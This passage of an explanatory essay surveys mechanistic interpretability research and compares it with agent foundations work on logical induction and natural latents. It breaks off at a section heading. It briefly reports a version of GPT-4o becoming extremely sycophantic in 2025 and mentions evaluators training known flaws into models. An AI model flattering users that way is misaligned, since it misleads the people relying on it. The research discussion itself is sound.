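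The clock method has to multiply numbers that depend on *a* by numbers that depend on *b*, and attention makes this easy. The pizza method needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can calculate. The researchers trained many networks, varying how much each could use attention. Networks mostly learned the clock when they could use attention freely and the pizza when they couldn't, with a fairly sharp change between the two. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and the researchers left the rest for future study.

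Researchers have since questioned whether the clock and the pizza are two different algorithms. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) hypothesizes that both turn a pair of angles into their sum and differ only in the steps between. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues for a single algorithm, at a more abstract level. Even if either paper is right, the distinction is still useful, because predicting a network's mistakes requires knowing whether it has trouble with opposite numbers.

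### Three explanations of the same network

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the rotation method to a harder task. The network receives two rearrangements of five objects and has to name the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. There are 120 possible rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs.

Mathematicians can represent each rearrangement by a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies the two, and then multiplies the result by the matrix that would undo each candidate answer. In their proposal, each candidate's score is the sum of the numbers on the final matrix's diagonal. For the right candidate, everything cancels and leaves the matrix that changes nothing,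 which has the largest possible diagonal sum. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

The researchers had four kinds of evidence. Two quantities predicted by the algorithm explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's 120 scores. The input and output weights looked like tables of the right matrices. The researchers could recover the matrix for the combined rearrangement from the hidden neurons. The network did worse than random guessing when they removed the part of the neurons' activity that corresponded to the larger of the two matrices it used.

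Ten months later, Stander, Yu and colleagues reported a different algorithm in the same kind of network (*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, 2023). They had noticed that the numbers reaching a neuron took only a few distinct values.

Suppose a neuron helps check whether object 1 ends up in place 5. The first rearrangement moves object 1 to place *i*, and the second fills place 5 with whatever is in place *j*. Object 1 ends up in place 5 only if *i* and *j* are the same. The neuron assigns a number to each place, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and subtracts the number for *j* from the number for *i*. If the result is not zero, the network can rule out all 24 rearrangements that put object 1 in place 5, which form what mathematicians call a coset. Together, the 25 checks, one for each pairing of object and place, leave only the right answer.

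Stander and colleagues tested this by making the neurons turn negative totals into positive ones instead of replacing them with zero. A neuron that replaces them with zero misses half of the mismatches, so the network needs other neurons to catch the rest. On their account the change should help, and the error did fall to a tiny fraction of its previous value. They saw no reason to expect this if the network worked by matrix multiplication.

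They also went through the earlier evidence point by point. They argued that the scores would show the same pattern if the network were counting cosets, and they found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They thank Chughtai in the acknowledgements for helpful discussions, and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

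In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues then found that each side had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how they work together. (This is not the Wu who replied to Makelov and colleagues.) In the main case, the matrices act on a four-dimensional space that contains five evenly spaced arrows, one for each object. Each matrix rearranges the arrows among the same five positions. Every neuron is tied to a pair of arrows. Its weights come from the matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had said. The weights are also constant across each coset, as Stander and colleagues had said, because every rearrangement in a coset sends a given arrow to the same position.

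Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size, but couldn't say why. The new explanation accounts for the difference, because the first kind needs only five arrows and so 25 pairs, while the second needs ten arrows and 100 pairs, which takes many more neurons.

To check their explanation, Wu and colleagues used it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. Trying all 14,400 pairs always gives a network's accuracy, but someone who understands the network should be able to guarantee a high accuracy with less work.

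1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far its score for the right answer is ahead of the next best. The explanation implies that this lead is the same for every pair, so one calculation is enough.
3. For each pair, calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must get all of these right.

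The researchers trained 100 networks. Trying every pair took 2.2 seconds on average, and the proof took 0.75 seconds. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but it guaranteed nothing for about half. The team inspected the failures and found that many of those networks didn't fit the explanation, for instance because some pairs of arrows were missing. A proof based on the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network. That doesn't refute the coset explanation, because the proof may have relied on needlessly pessimistic assumptions about details that the explanation leaves open.

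Wu and colleagues also repeated the earlier team's interventions on a network they knew the coset explanation could not fit, and the results still seemed to support that explanation. An explanation can therefore pass several sensible interventions and still be wrong or incomplete. This matters for language models too, because interventions are the main evidence for most circuits found in them.

Over 20 months, three largely separate groups worked on the same problem, identified what was wrong or missing in earlier answers, and ended with an explanation that kept what was right in both of them. Kuhn would have recognised this as normal science. The work depended on each group being able to train the same small network, try every possible input and draw on well-developed mathematics, and language models don't provide these conditions. Even so, Stander and colleagues found the project hard and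 were surprised by the circuits they discovered, and Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks.

### Features chosen by the experimenter

A simple task tells researchers which outputs are right, but not which features the network should represent. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, solved this by inventing the features. Each input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature. A feature is 0 with probability *S*, called its sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then rebuild it:

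*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

The columns of *W* are the directions that the network assigns to the features, *W*ᵀ is the same grid of weights with rows and columns swapped, and *b* is a list of constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is:

*L* = Σ *Iᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*′)²

The sum runs over all inputs and features, and *Iᵢ* is the importance of feature *i*. In one experiment the network had only two numbers in which to store five features. When all the features were usually present, it stored only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

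The simplest case, with two equally important features and one number to store them in, shows why sparsity has this effect. The network could store only the first feature and guess the average for the second. If *p* is the chance that a feature is present, the average squared error is then *p*/3 − *p*²/4. Or the network could store both features by giving them the directions 1 and −1. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 0.6, *h* is 0.6 and the two outputs before ReLU are 0.6 and −0.6. ReLU turns the second into 0, so both are exactly right. Errors occur only when both features are present and partly cancel out, so the average squared error is *p*²/3.

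| Chance that a feature is present | Error if the network stores one | Error if it stores both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Storing both features is better once each is absent more than three-sevenths of the time. Without ReLU, the −0.6 would count as an error, and superposition would never be worthwhile. When Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity and importance in trained networks, they found similarly abrupt switches between strategies.

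This was strong evidence that superposition can happen in a neural network, which researchers had only suspected, but it is much weaker evidence about language models. The researchers chose features that are sparse, independent and more numerous than the neurons because they thought real features were like that. They wrote that it was very unclear which results would carry over to real networks, and suspected that the neat geometric shapes were partly a quirk of the toy model.

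Other researchers have used the toy model for experiments that they couldn't do on a real one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) used it to test whether superposition makes networks easier to fool with tiny changes to the input. This required measuring superposition exactly, which is impossible in a real network because nobody has a list of its true features. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used the toy model to test a form of parameter decomposition, since each column of *W* should come out as one mechanism. Four years after the original study, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) examines when such a network represents all of its features and when it drops some.

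A method can pass this kind of test and still disappoint. Superposition was the main reason to expect sparse autoencoders to work, but they later had problems with both real models and more demanding artificial data.

### Networks built from a program

Researchers can know a model's complete algorithm by writing it themselves. Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that converts short programs, written in a language called RASP, into transformer weights. RASP's operations match the parts of a transformer. Some change the value at each position separately, as a layer of neurons does. Others select certain positions and average their values, as an attention head does.

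One example program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", it first marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The compiler lists these steps and works out which values each one can produce. It turns the first step into a layer of neurons and the second into an attention head, puts them in the right order, and gives every variable its own dimensions in the network's running vector. Then it fills in the weights.

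If an interpretability method's account of this network differs from the known answer, the method is wrong. But the network looks very little like a trained one, because most of its weights and activations are zero and no two variables share dimensions. Lindner and colleagues compressed the running vector to force variables to share dimensions. The network dropped unnecessary variables and stored less important ones in superposition, but the parts that had been entirely zero stayed in place.

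Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found a more realistic way to build a known circuit into a model. They start with an ordinary transformer and assign each step of the program to one part of the transformer. During training, they run the program on one input but replace a step's value with its value from another input. For example, they might run it on "xacx" but use the marks from "aaca", which are all 0, so that every fraction becomes 0. They make the same swap in the matching part of the transformer and train the transformer to match the program's output.

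This alone doesn't prevent the transformer from doing some of the computation in parts that have no assigned step. The researchers therefore swap activations in those parts too, and penalise any change in the output. The resulting weights look much more like those of a normally trained network than the compiler's do. The benchmark contains 86 such transformers, including one with a simplified version of the circuit for sentences about Mary and John.

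Because the true circuit is known, researchers can count the parts a search method includes correctly and those it includes by mistake. Gupta and colleagues tested five methods. ACDC, which removes connections one by one if they make little difference, clearly beat a method that learns which parts to keep. An earlier comparison without known circuits had been hard to interpret. Plain attribution patching did poorly, as expected given its errors where the network responds non-linearly. A version that averages gradients over several steps between the two inputs being compared was nearly as good as ACDC.

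These networks may still be easier to interpret than natural ones. Each does a single task, so it has too few features to show superposition. The training also discourages other parts from taking over when a researcher disables one, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2. A search method could do well on all 86 networks and still be misled by a real model's backup parts.

Researchers now also use these networks to test AI agents as researchers. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 84 of these circuits with 163 labelled parts, in which AI agents have to explain what each part does. Language models have probably read about the field's famous circuits, so a test needs unfamiliar ones whose answers the researchers know.

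### Getting closer to real models

Few researchers claim that results on toy models carry over automatically. Nanda and colleagues wrote that their analysis took a lot of manual work and their measures of progress applied to only one task. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks with different random starting weights learned different sets of matrices, and concluded that studying one network isn't enough to understand others. They argued that if only general principles carry over, researchers should develop automated methods that work directly on the models they care about.

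One response is to compare methods on real language models, without a known answer. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), does this through two competitions covering four tasks and five models. The first scores methods for finding the parts of a model that matter for a task, based on how well the resulting circuits, at various sizes, reproduce the model's behaviour. The second scores methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable, based on whether changing the variable there changes the model's behaviour as expected.

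Attribution methods and methods that learn which parts to keep did best in the first competition. Distributed alignment search, which learns from examples which directions to swap, won the second. Sparse autoencoder features did no better there than individual neurons. Later that year, several teams worked on the benchmark in a shared task. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several search methods and filtering out unstable parts improved the circuits, and non-linear methods got better at finding variables.

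A common benchmark lets researchers agree on which method scored higher, which was often impossible when each paper chose its own tasks and ablations. They still can't be sure that the method with the higher score gives the truer explanation. Distributed alignment search trains on much the same kind of intervention that the benchmark tests. The dispute over misleading directions was about whether success at such interventions proves that a model uses the direction. Wu and colleagues' experience with the group networks is another reason for caution. Evaluators face a related problem and sometimes solve it by training a known flaw into a full-size model.

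Another response is to train language models that are easier to understand. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections for researchers to trace. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. The few parts in a circuit were sufficient for its task, and they were also necessary, since removing them severely damaged performance.

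These sparse models learn from real text and nobody chooses their algorithms in advance, so they are more realistic than compiled networks but have no ground truth. They may also solve a task differently from an ordinary model, just as pizza and clock networks solve the same task differently. To connect the two kinds of model, the OpenAI researchers trained sparse models together with "bridges", which convert an existing ordinary model's activations into the sparse model's and back. A computation can then pass through some layers of each model and still predict text well. If researchers can use a mechanism found in the sparse model to predict the effects of interventions on the ordinary one, that would be much better evidence about the ordinary model than a clear circuit in the sparse model alone.

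*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tried to explain weights one at a time. This worked for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, far more than in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model used for comparison. The researchers see sparse models as useful for developing methods of interpreting weights, which others could apply to ordinary models once someone finds a way to split those models' weights into equally meaningful pieces.

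## Results that machine-learning researchers can check and build on

People trained in machine learning can read, review, repeat and extend interpretability papers without first accepting a theory of AI risk. Someone who dismisses every worry about AI catastrophe can still download GPT-2 small, remove the attention heads that copy the name "Mary" and measure how much the model's preference for "Mary" over the other name falls. The social explanation for interpretability's resemblance to normal science starts from this fact, because it means the field can draw on a much larger profession than alignment research has of its own.

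### Repeating Anthropic's method on open models

Anthropic's researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by drawing attribution graphs, diagrams that show which features influenced which others on a single prompt. To get the features, they trained transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder imitates what a layer of neurons does to its input, using only a few features at a time. Outsiders couldn't repeat this work on Claude, but *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research, reports on attempts to repeat and extend the method on small open models.

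Given the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Google's Gemma 2 2B activated features for Texas and then features that promote the word "Austin". It also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Goodfire's researchers gave GPT-2 the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which it should continue with a number above 11. One feature suppressed numbers below 11, but only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. These findings differ somewhat from an earlier account of the same task, probably because transcoders are trained to use few features at a time.

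The findings on addition conflicted more sharply. Other researchers had evidence that language models add with trigonometry, much as small networks do in modular addition. The attribution graphs instead contained features that work like lookup-table entries, each for a particular combination of inputs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues concluded that transcoders can break up geometric structure that is present in the model. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds in general.

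Several groups got the method to work and agreed on some of its faults. They were less independent than they appear, since Lindsey and Ameisen had led the original studies and members of an Anthropic fellowship programme wrote the main software library. EleutherAI's separate library and Goodfire's in-house version are better evidence that outsiders could rebuild the method.

Anyone can now make an attribution graph on Neuronpedia without setting up any computers, and users had made more than 7,000 by August 2025. At that point, nobody had used open models to reproduce a version of the method that also traces attention. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University in China, has since extended the method to attention, and Neuronpedia supports this version on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

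### How newcomers join

Many newcomers enter the field through MATS, a programme that pairs them with experienced AI safety mentors. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* (2025), Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours working on an interpretability problem of their choice and write up what they had learned. According to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications* (2025), about 32 of them would join a five-week online phase, and about eight would go on to 12 weeks of research in Berkeley. A 12-hour test makes sense only if beginners can make progress so quickly and someone who doesn't know them can judge the result.

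Some of these newcomers build the tools that later ones use. Joseph Bloom, whom Nanda mentored, has maintained TransformerLens and wrote SAE Lens, a library for sparse autoencoders. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

The field also has a published list of unsolved puzzles, compiled by Sharkey and colleagues. It appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025, so reviewers for a general machine-learning journal accepted it as a contribution to their subject.

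### How many people and papers

The best available counts put interpretability far ahead of agent foundations and scalable oversight, and slightly ahead of evaluations.

| Area | Papers and posts, December 2024 to November 2025 | Full-time staff, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 202 | 122 |
| Evaluations | 183 | 100 |
| Scalable oversight | 25 | No separate figure |
| Agent foundations | 10 | 8 |

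The paper counts come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), whose compilers spent about two hours on each line of research. The interpretability count is the sum of the papers under 14 headings in the section *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, so a paper listed under two headings counts twice. The evaluations section includes 57 papers in which researchers attacked models or deliberately provoked bad behaviour. The closest section to scalable oversight is *Make AI solve it*, though seven of its 25 papers are about models that explain models and could equally belong to interpretability. Agent foundations is one heading in *Theory*, which has 65 entries.

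These counts are biased towards the explanation they might support. According to the review's *Methodology*, the compilers tried to include early and hard-to-explain work but mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning things one can already write a paper about. The counts therefore omit a theorist who spends the year on a private document and a few conversations.

The staff figures come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which used an AI search tool to find organisations and estimated how many people worked at each from its website. It puts each organisation in a single category, so all 40 people listed for Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, while all 30 listed for Google DeepMind count as miscellaneous, although that company has a well-known interpretability team. Scalable oversight also falls under miscellaneous. An academic objected in the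 comments that the method misses people who work on safety at organisations that don't describe themselves as safety organisations.

Arb Research made its own rough estimate that 100 to 200 people work on reverse engineering and 50 to 100 on sparse autoencoders and similar methods. It estimated that only 2 to 20 work on training strong models under the supervision of weaker ones, and 10 or fewer on each line of theory for which it gave a figure. The two sources differ in the details but give the same order of magnitude.

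MATS's *Winter 2024* lists 63 fellows and 20 mentors for the winter 2023–24 intake. MATS reported in a retrospective that 52% of the presentations at the end featured interpretability. What the fellows worked on depended on which mentors were available as well as on what applicants wanted.

The numbers of people and papers fit the social explanation when interpretability is compared with agent foundations. But they do little to explain why interpretability should look more like normal science than evaluations does, since evaluations has almost as many of both.

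### Iterators and connectors

For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS interviewed 31 researchers, funders and leaders of organisations. They sorted researchers into three loose types. Iterators run many experiments quickly and learn from each one, usually within an existing line of work. Connectors link theory to experiment and come up with new lines of work. Amplifiers mainly manage and communicate. The report classes Olah and Nanda as iterators, although Olah helped to start a field, so the boundary between iterators and connectors is not sharp.

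Nearly everyone wanted iterators. The large AI companies had a backlog of experiments to run. Small organisations had typically formed around one connector's idea and had little use for another connector. When asked about hiring another person with big ideas, one interviewee said the ideas "would have to be really good". Funders of independent researchers preferred proposals in a few established directions to proposals in many new ones. Academics also wanted iterators most, but valued connectors more than the companies did.

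Training is also easier in a field with plenty of small, checkable problems, because such problems suit iterators. A technically able person with a defined problem and some colleagues can produce useful work fairly soon. A connector may need years of reading and argument before producing anything, and employers find it hard to tell in advance who will succeed. Iterators' results also make it easier for the next funder to see what earlier funding produced.

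This resembles Kuhn's normal science, in which scientists work on problems their community has already accepted, but here the agreement is partly among employers. A person can extend a line of work because it offers a job, without believing that its concepts are right. Employers also want iterators for evaluations and other experimental work, so the demand is not specific to interpretability.

MATS followed up its 2024 report with 23 interviews in late 2025. Organisations still preferred iterators, but most technical ones expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more routine experiments. Organisations were also short of senior people to supervise the many juniors trying to get in. MATS describes its findings as impressions from interviews and has not formally checked how well the 2024 report held up. If the forecast is right, interpretability will lose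 some of its advantage as a place for beginners, though its small, checkable problems might suit AI systems doing research just as well.

### The interpretability researchers who were already there

The field's history does not fit the social explanation well. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how two communities came to study the inside of language models using much the same methods but with little contact between them.

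The older community worked in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. By 2016 it was publishing studies of what grammatical information neural networks represent. Researchers used probes, examined single neurons and sometimes tested their claims by intervening on the network. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and in 2020 the field's main conference gave interpretability its own track.

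Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image classifiers. In that field, "interpretability" then mostly meant saliency maps, and studying circuits was new. When his group turned to language models in 2021, other people had already been pursuing similar aims there for years.

Many of the researchers who followed came from outside natural language processing or machine learning, and they had often joined because they were persuaded by arguments about existential risk. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. The field therefore produced several of its best-known results before it relied much on academic review.

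When mechanistic researchers began to publish at conferences, the older community complained that they were reinventing its methods and ignoring its literature. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one prominent paper did not engage with about five years of relevant work. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed explanations offered deeper insight into a model's behaviour. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that some of the work was new. For example, earlier studies had described predictable attention heads one at a time, while the account of how a model continues a repeated phrase explained how pairs of heads work together.

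Besides the lack of credit, critics complained that interpretability researchers were repeating mistakes already found in other fields. By 2019, researchers in natural language processing had found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, and they had developed controls to deal with this. In 2025, Heap and colleagues reported a closely related failure in the standard score for sparse autoencoders, which the field had relied on for years. Critics make the same point about older work on explainable machine learning, including saliency maps. Making papers public doesn't prevent repeated mistakes if the people who could recognise those mistakes don't read the papers.

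The division has since become less clear. Probing was common long before the term "mechanistic interpretability" existed, and researchers now often classify it as a mechanistic method. Arb Research lists Belinkov among the people working on reverse engineering, and BlackboxNLP hosted the 2025 competition on the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews probes and other methods from natural language processing alongside circuits, and discusses when the simpler ones are enough.

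### Whether the standards or the people came first

The work may have been legible first and attracted people who then built shared standards, or existing standards may have made it legible. The dates give some support for both explanations.

The field had exemplars, results that showed researchers what good work looked like, before it had most of its present workforce. The curve detectors date from 2020, and the indirect-object circuit and the toy models of superposition from 2022. In the field-growth figures, 57 of the 122 interpretability staff work at organisations that started in 2024, though some of them will have moved from older groups.

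Interpretability researchers took other standards from machine learning, such as testing on new data and comparing a method with a simple alternative. Smith and colleagues used both when they showed that a linear probe beat sparse autoencoders. A reviewer can understand that result without having a view about features or circuits.

Standards specific to interpretability mostly came later. Zhang and Nanda's advice on corrupted prompts dates from 2023, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues from 2025, and much of the systematic checking of circuits from 2025 and 2026. Producing these probably took many researchers, because somebody has to run the same search thousands of times or repeat a well-known result on a model its discoverers didn't test.

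Most likely, a few striking examples and easy tools first attracted people, who applied the general standards of machine learning and then began to develop narrower ones. More people check results because they can follow the work, but researchers have not settled what counts as an explanation.

### Money and a founding group

Sponsorship could produce much of the same growth. Anthropic and Goodfire employ 69 of the 122 staff counted in the field-growth figures, and Goodfire's business is interpretability. Arb Research describes the funders of work on sparse autoencoders as "everyone, roughly", and Saphra and Wiegreffe write that charities have given millions of dollars in grants. They also write that researchers from the older community began to call their own work mechanistic when they saw where the energy and resources were, so some of the apparent growth may be existing work under a new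 label.

Money alone can't explain why interpretability looks different from evaluations and scalable oversight, because companies and charities fund those too. But it can explain why so many people worked on one method at once. After Anthropic published promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023, other groups quickly produced many follow-up studies. Arb Research still counted 44 papers on such methods in the year to November 2025, more than under any other interpretability heading, even though Google DeepMind's team had made them a lower priority in March. That team has also released a new set of autoencoders and transcoders for Gemma 3, which Neuronpedia hosts, and shared tools like these can keep a line of work going after some of its leaders have lost confidence in it.

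The founding group, Olah's team, publishes unfinished ideas as well as long illustrated essays. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) asks readers to treat its results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. This lets outsiders see early work that most laboratories keep to themselves, and it gives one company a large influence on what others do next.

The field's agreement may partly reflect a shared style rather than a shared paradigm, but it can't have been only loyalty to the founders, because much of it outlasted the disappointment with sparse autoencoders. In a popular 2022 guide, Nanda wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that he counted activation patching as mechanistic but not the well-known study he credited with it, which had used the technique to edit facts in a model. They also quote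 another researcher's suspicion that the distinction depends mainly on the authors' social network.

### Machine-learning researchers who remain unconvinced

Machine-learning researchers can check interpretability results without caring about them. Potts, an interpretability researcher, wrote in 2025 that people in his field are used to responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal. Sceptics doubt that large networks have usable explanations. They also say that AI is an engineering discipline in which analysis is overrated, and that interpretability has not led to major improvements. Some add that simple systems trained at a larger scale will beat anything designed with human insight.

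Potts thinks interpretability has a better record than that. In 2013 a new way of visualising what a network responds to helped two researchers find a better image classifier. More recently, the discovery of how models continue repeated phrases helped others design alternatives to the transformer. He also counts less formal analysis, such as the study of how models keep track of word order, which helped make very long prompts possible. Including such analysis makes interpretability look more useful, but much of it is ordinary machine learning and draws little on the study of circuits or features.

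He finds the sceptics' arguments about safety the hardest to answer. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to identify a circuit in the model to find or fix the problem.

This scepticism limits the social explanation. Machine-learning researchers can judge whether an interpretability result is correct, but many of them judge its importance by whether it improves a model, and most papers on circuits don't try to improve one. This is consistent with Sharkey's remark that the field has had to fight for recognition within machine learning. Potts recommends deeper theory, more practical successes, and research on questions other than AI safety as ways to recruit more of his colleagues.

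## Agent foundations: mathematics about agents in general

Researchers in agent foundations start with a word such as "belief", "goal" or "agent", which people use confidently but struggle to define. They propose a mathematical definition, prove what follows from it, and ask whether the definition captures what they had in mind.

One common definition treats an agent as anything that behaves as though it had a utility function, a score for every outcome, and always chose the action with the highest expected score. Theorems support this definition by showing, roughly, that anything that can't be cheated out of money through a series of trades must behave this way. In the podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (AXRP, 2022), Wentworth describes trying the definition on a financial market. An ideal market should have a utility function because it gives away no free money,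 but he then came across a result from economics that it need not have one.

A researcher could respond by denying that markets are agents or looking for a broader definition that includes them. The mathematics is the same either way. People agree that a human is an agent and a rock isn't, but many definitions fit such clear cases.

### Logical induction

Suppose a program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. Someone who has read the program but not run it doesn't know what it will print, and no observation of the outside world would help. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses how a reasoner should handle this kind of uncertainty. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this uncertainty, because it makes whatever follows from a statement at least as probable as the statement. Every mathematical truth follows from 1 + 1 =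 2, so a reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be certain of every other mathematical truth too.

Researchers had known about the problem since at least 1950, but it wasn't clear what would count as a solution, so they collected properties that a good reasoner should have. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17. For example, the reasoner should give a probability of about 10% to the claim that some distant digit of π is a 7, and should expect its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones. It should also approach certainty about a general rule as it checks more cases. The 17 properties are not all compatible, because no computer program can have beliefs that become logically consistent in the long run and also approach certainty about general rules in this way.

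The proposed definition treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and traders can buy or sell at the reasoner's price. A slow process publishes new proofs every day. On any day, a trader's holdings have some value in each world that the proofs so far have not ruled out. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if the time needed to work out its trades for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

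Suppose the reasoner prices a statement at 30 cents and its negation at 50 cents. A trader can buy both for 80 cents and be certain of receiving $1, without knowing what the statement is about. If the gap lasted, the profits would grow forever, so a logical inductor has to close it. Its prices also have to settle. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy one share each time it was low and sell it when it was high, making at least 20 cents per cycle at little risk. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) extends this argument to any pattern in mathematics that a program can identify efficiently, because a trader could profit if the prices never came to reflect the pattern.

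The main theorem is that a computer can run a logical inductor. Each day, the algorithm adds more traders from a list of all efficient traders to a single firm, with budgets that limit the firm's total losses. It then sets prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. If any one trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so these prices prevent every trader on the list from exploiting it.

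A sentence about its own price, such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today", could break this scheme. If traders bought whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold otherwise, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allow only traders whose orders change continuously with the price, which guarantees that a stable price exists.

The algorithm was designed to meet only two of the 17 demands: that a computer can run it and that nobody can exploit it in practice. Ten others followed as a result. This is good evidence that the definition isn't arbitrary, because it produced properties that earlier researchers had wanted for separate reasons.

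The definition leaves out much of what the remaining demands require. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and no program can work out in advance how long it will take to become nearly certain of each provable statement. It can't choose which questions to work on. It isn't guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would follow if a false statement were true, which an agent may need when it considers an action it won't take. It also doesn't explain how people invent new theories that account for old observations, since it finds patterns by trying every efficient method in turn.

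### Natural latents

Two agents can make identical predictions while thinking in quite different terms. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from confusion about when one of them can be sure that the other's concepts contain its own.

Their two agents, Alice and Bob, agree about the probabilities of two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains the connection between the observations by a latent, a variable that neither agent observes directly. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

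mediation: P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ)

redundancy: Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

Mediation means that, given Λ, neither observation carries further information about the other. Redundancy means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. For example, if *X*₁ and *X*₂ are eight-digit numbers whose first four digits always match and whose other digits are random, the four shared digits are a natural latent.

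The theorem guarantees that if Alice's latent is natural, anyone can work it out from any latent Bob uses that fully explains the connection. Bob's latent may include other information, but it must include the four shared digits to explain why the numbers match. The theorem also shows that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent, or *X*₂, because each trivially explains its connection with the other. To have the guarantee, Alice's latent must therefore follow from *X*₁ alone and from *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

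For example, any reasonably large portion of a gas gives a good estimate of its temperature. Once the temperature is known, one portion gives almost no further information about another that is far away. Two scientists' theories of the gas may differ, but both should therefore include something from which the temperature can be calculated.

Exact natural latents are rare. Two coins that match 80% of the time have none, because nothing about one coin can be known for certain from the other, yet their correlation still needs explaining. Wentworth and Lorell therefore prove an approximate version of their theorem. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about the majority in the first is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. The theorem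 then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

These guarantees apply only to agents who already agree on the predictions and on how to divide the world into *X*₁ and *X*₂. They don't show which parts of the world have natural latents or whether a particular neural network uses them.

### A proof with a mistake in it

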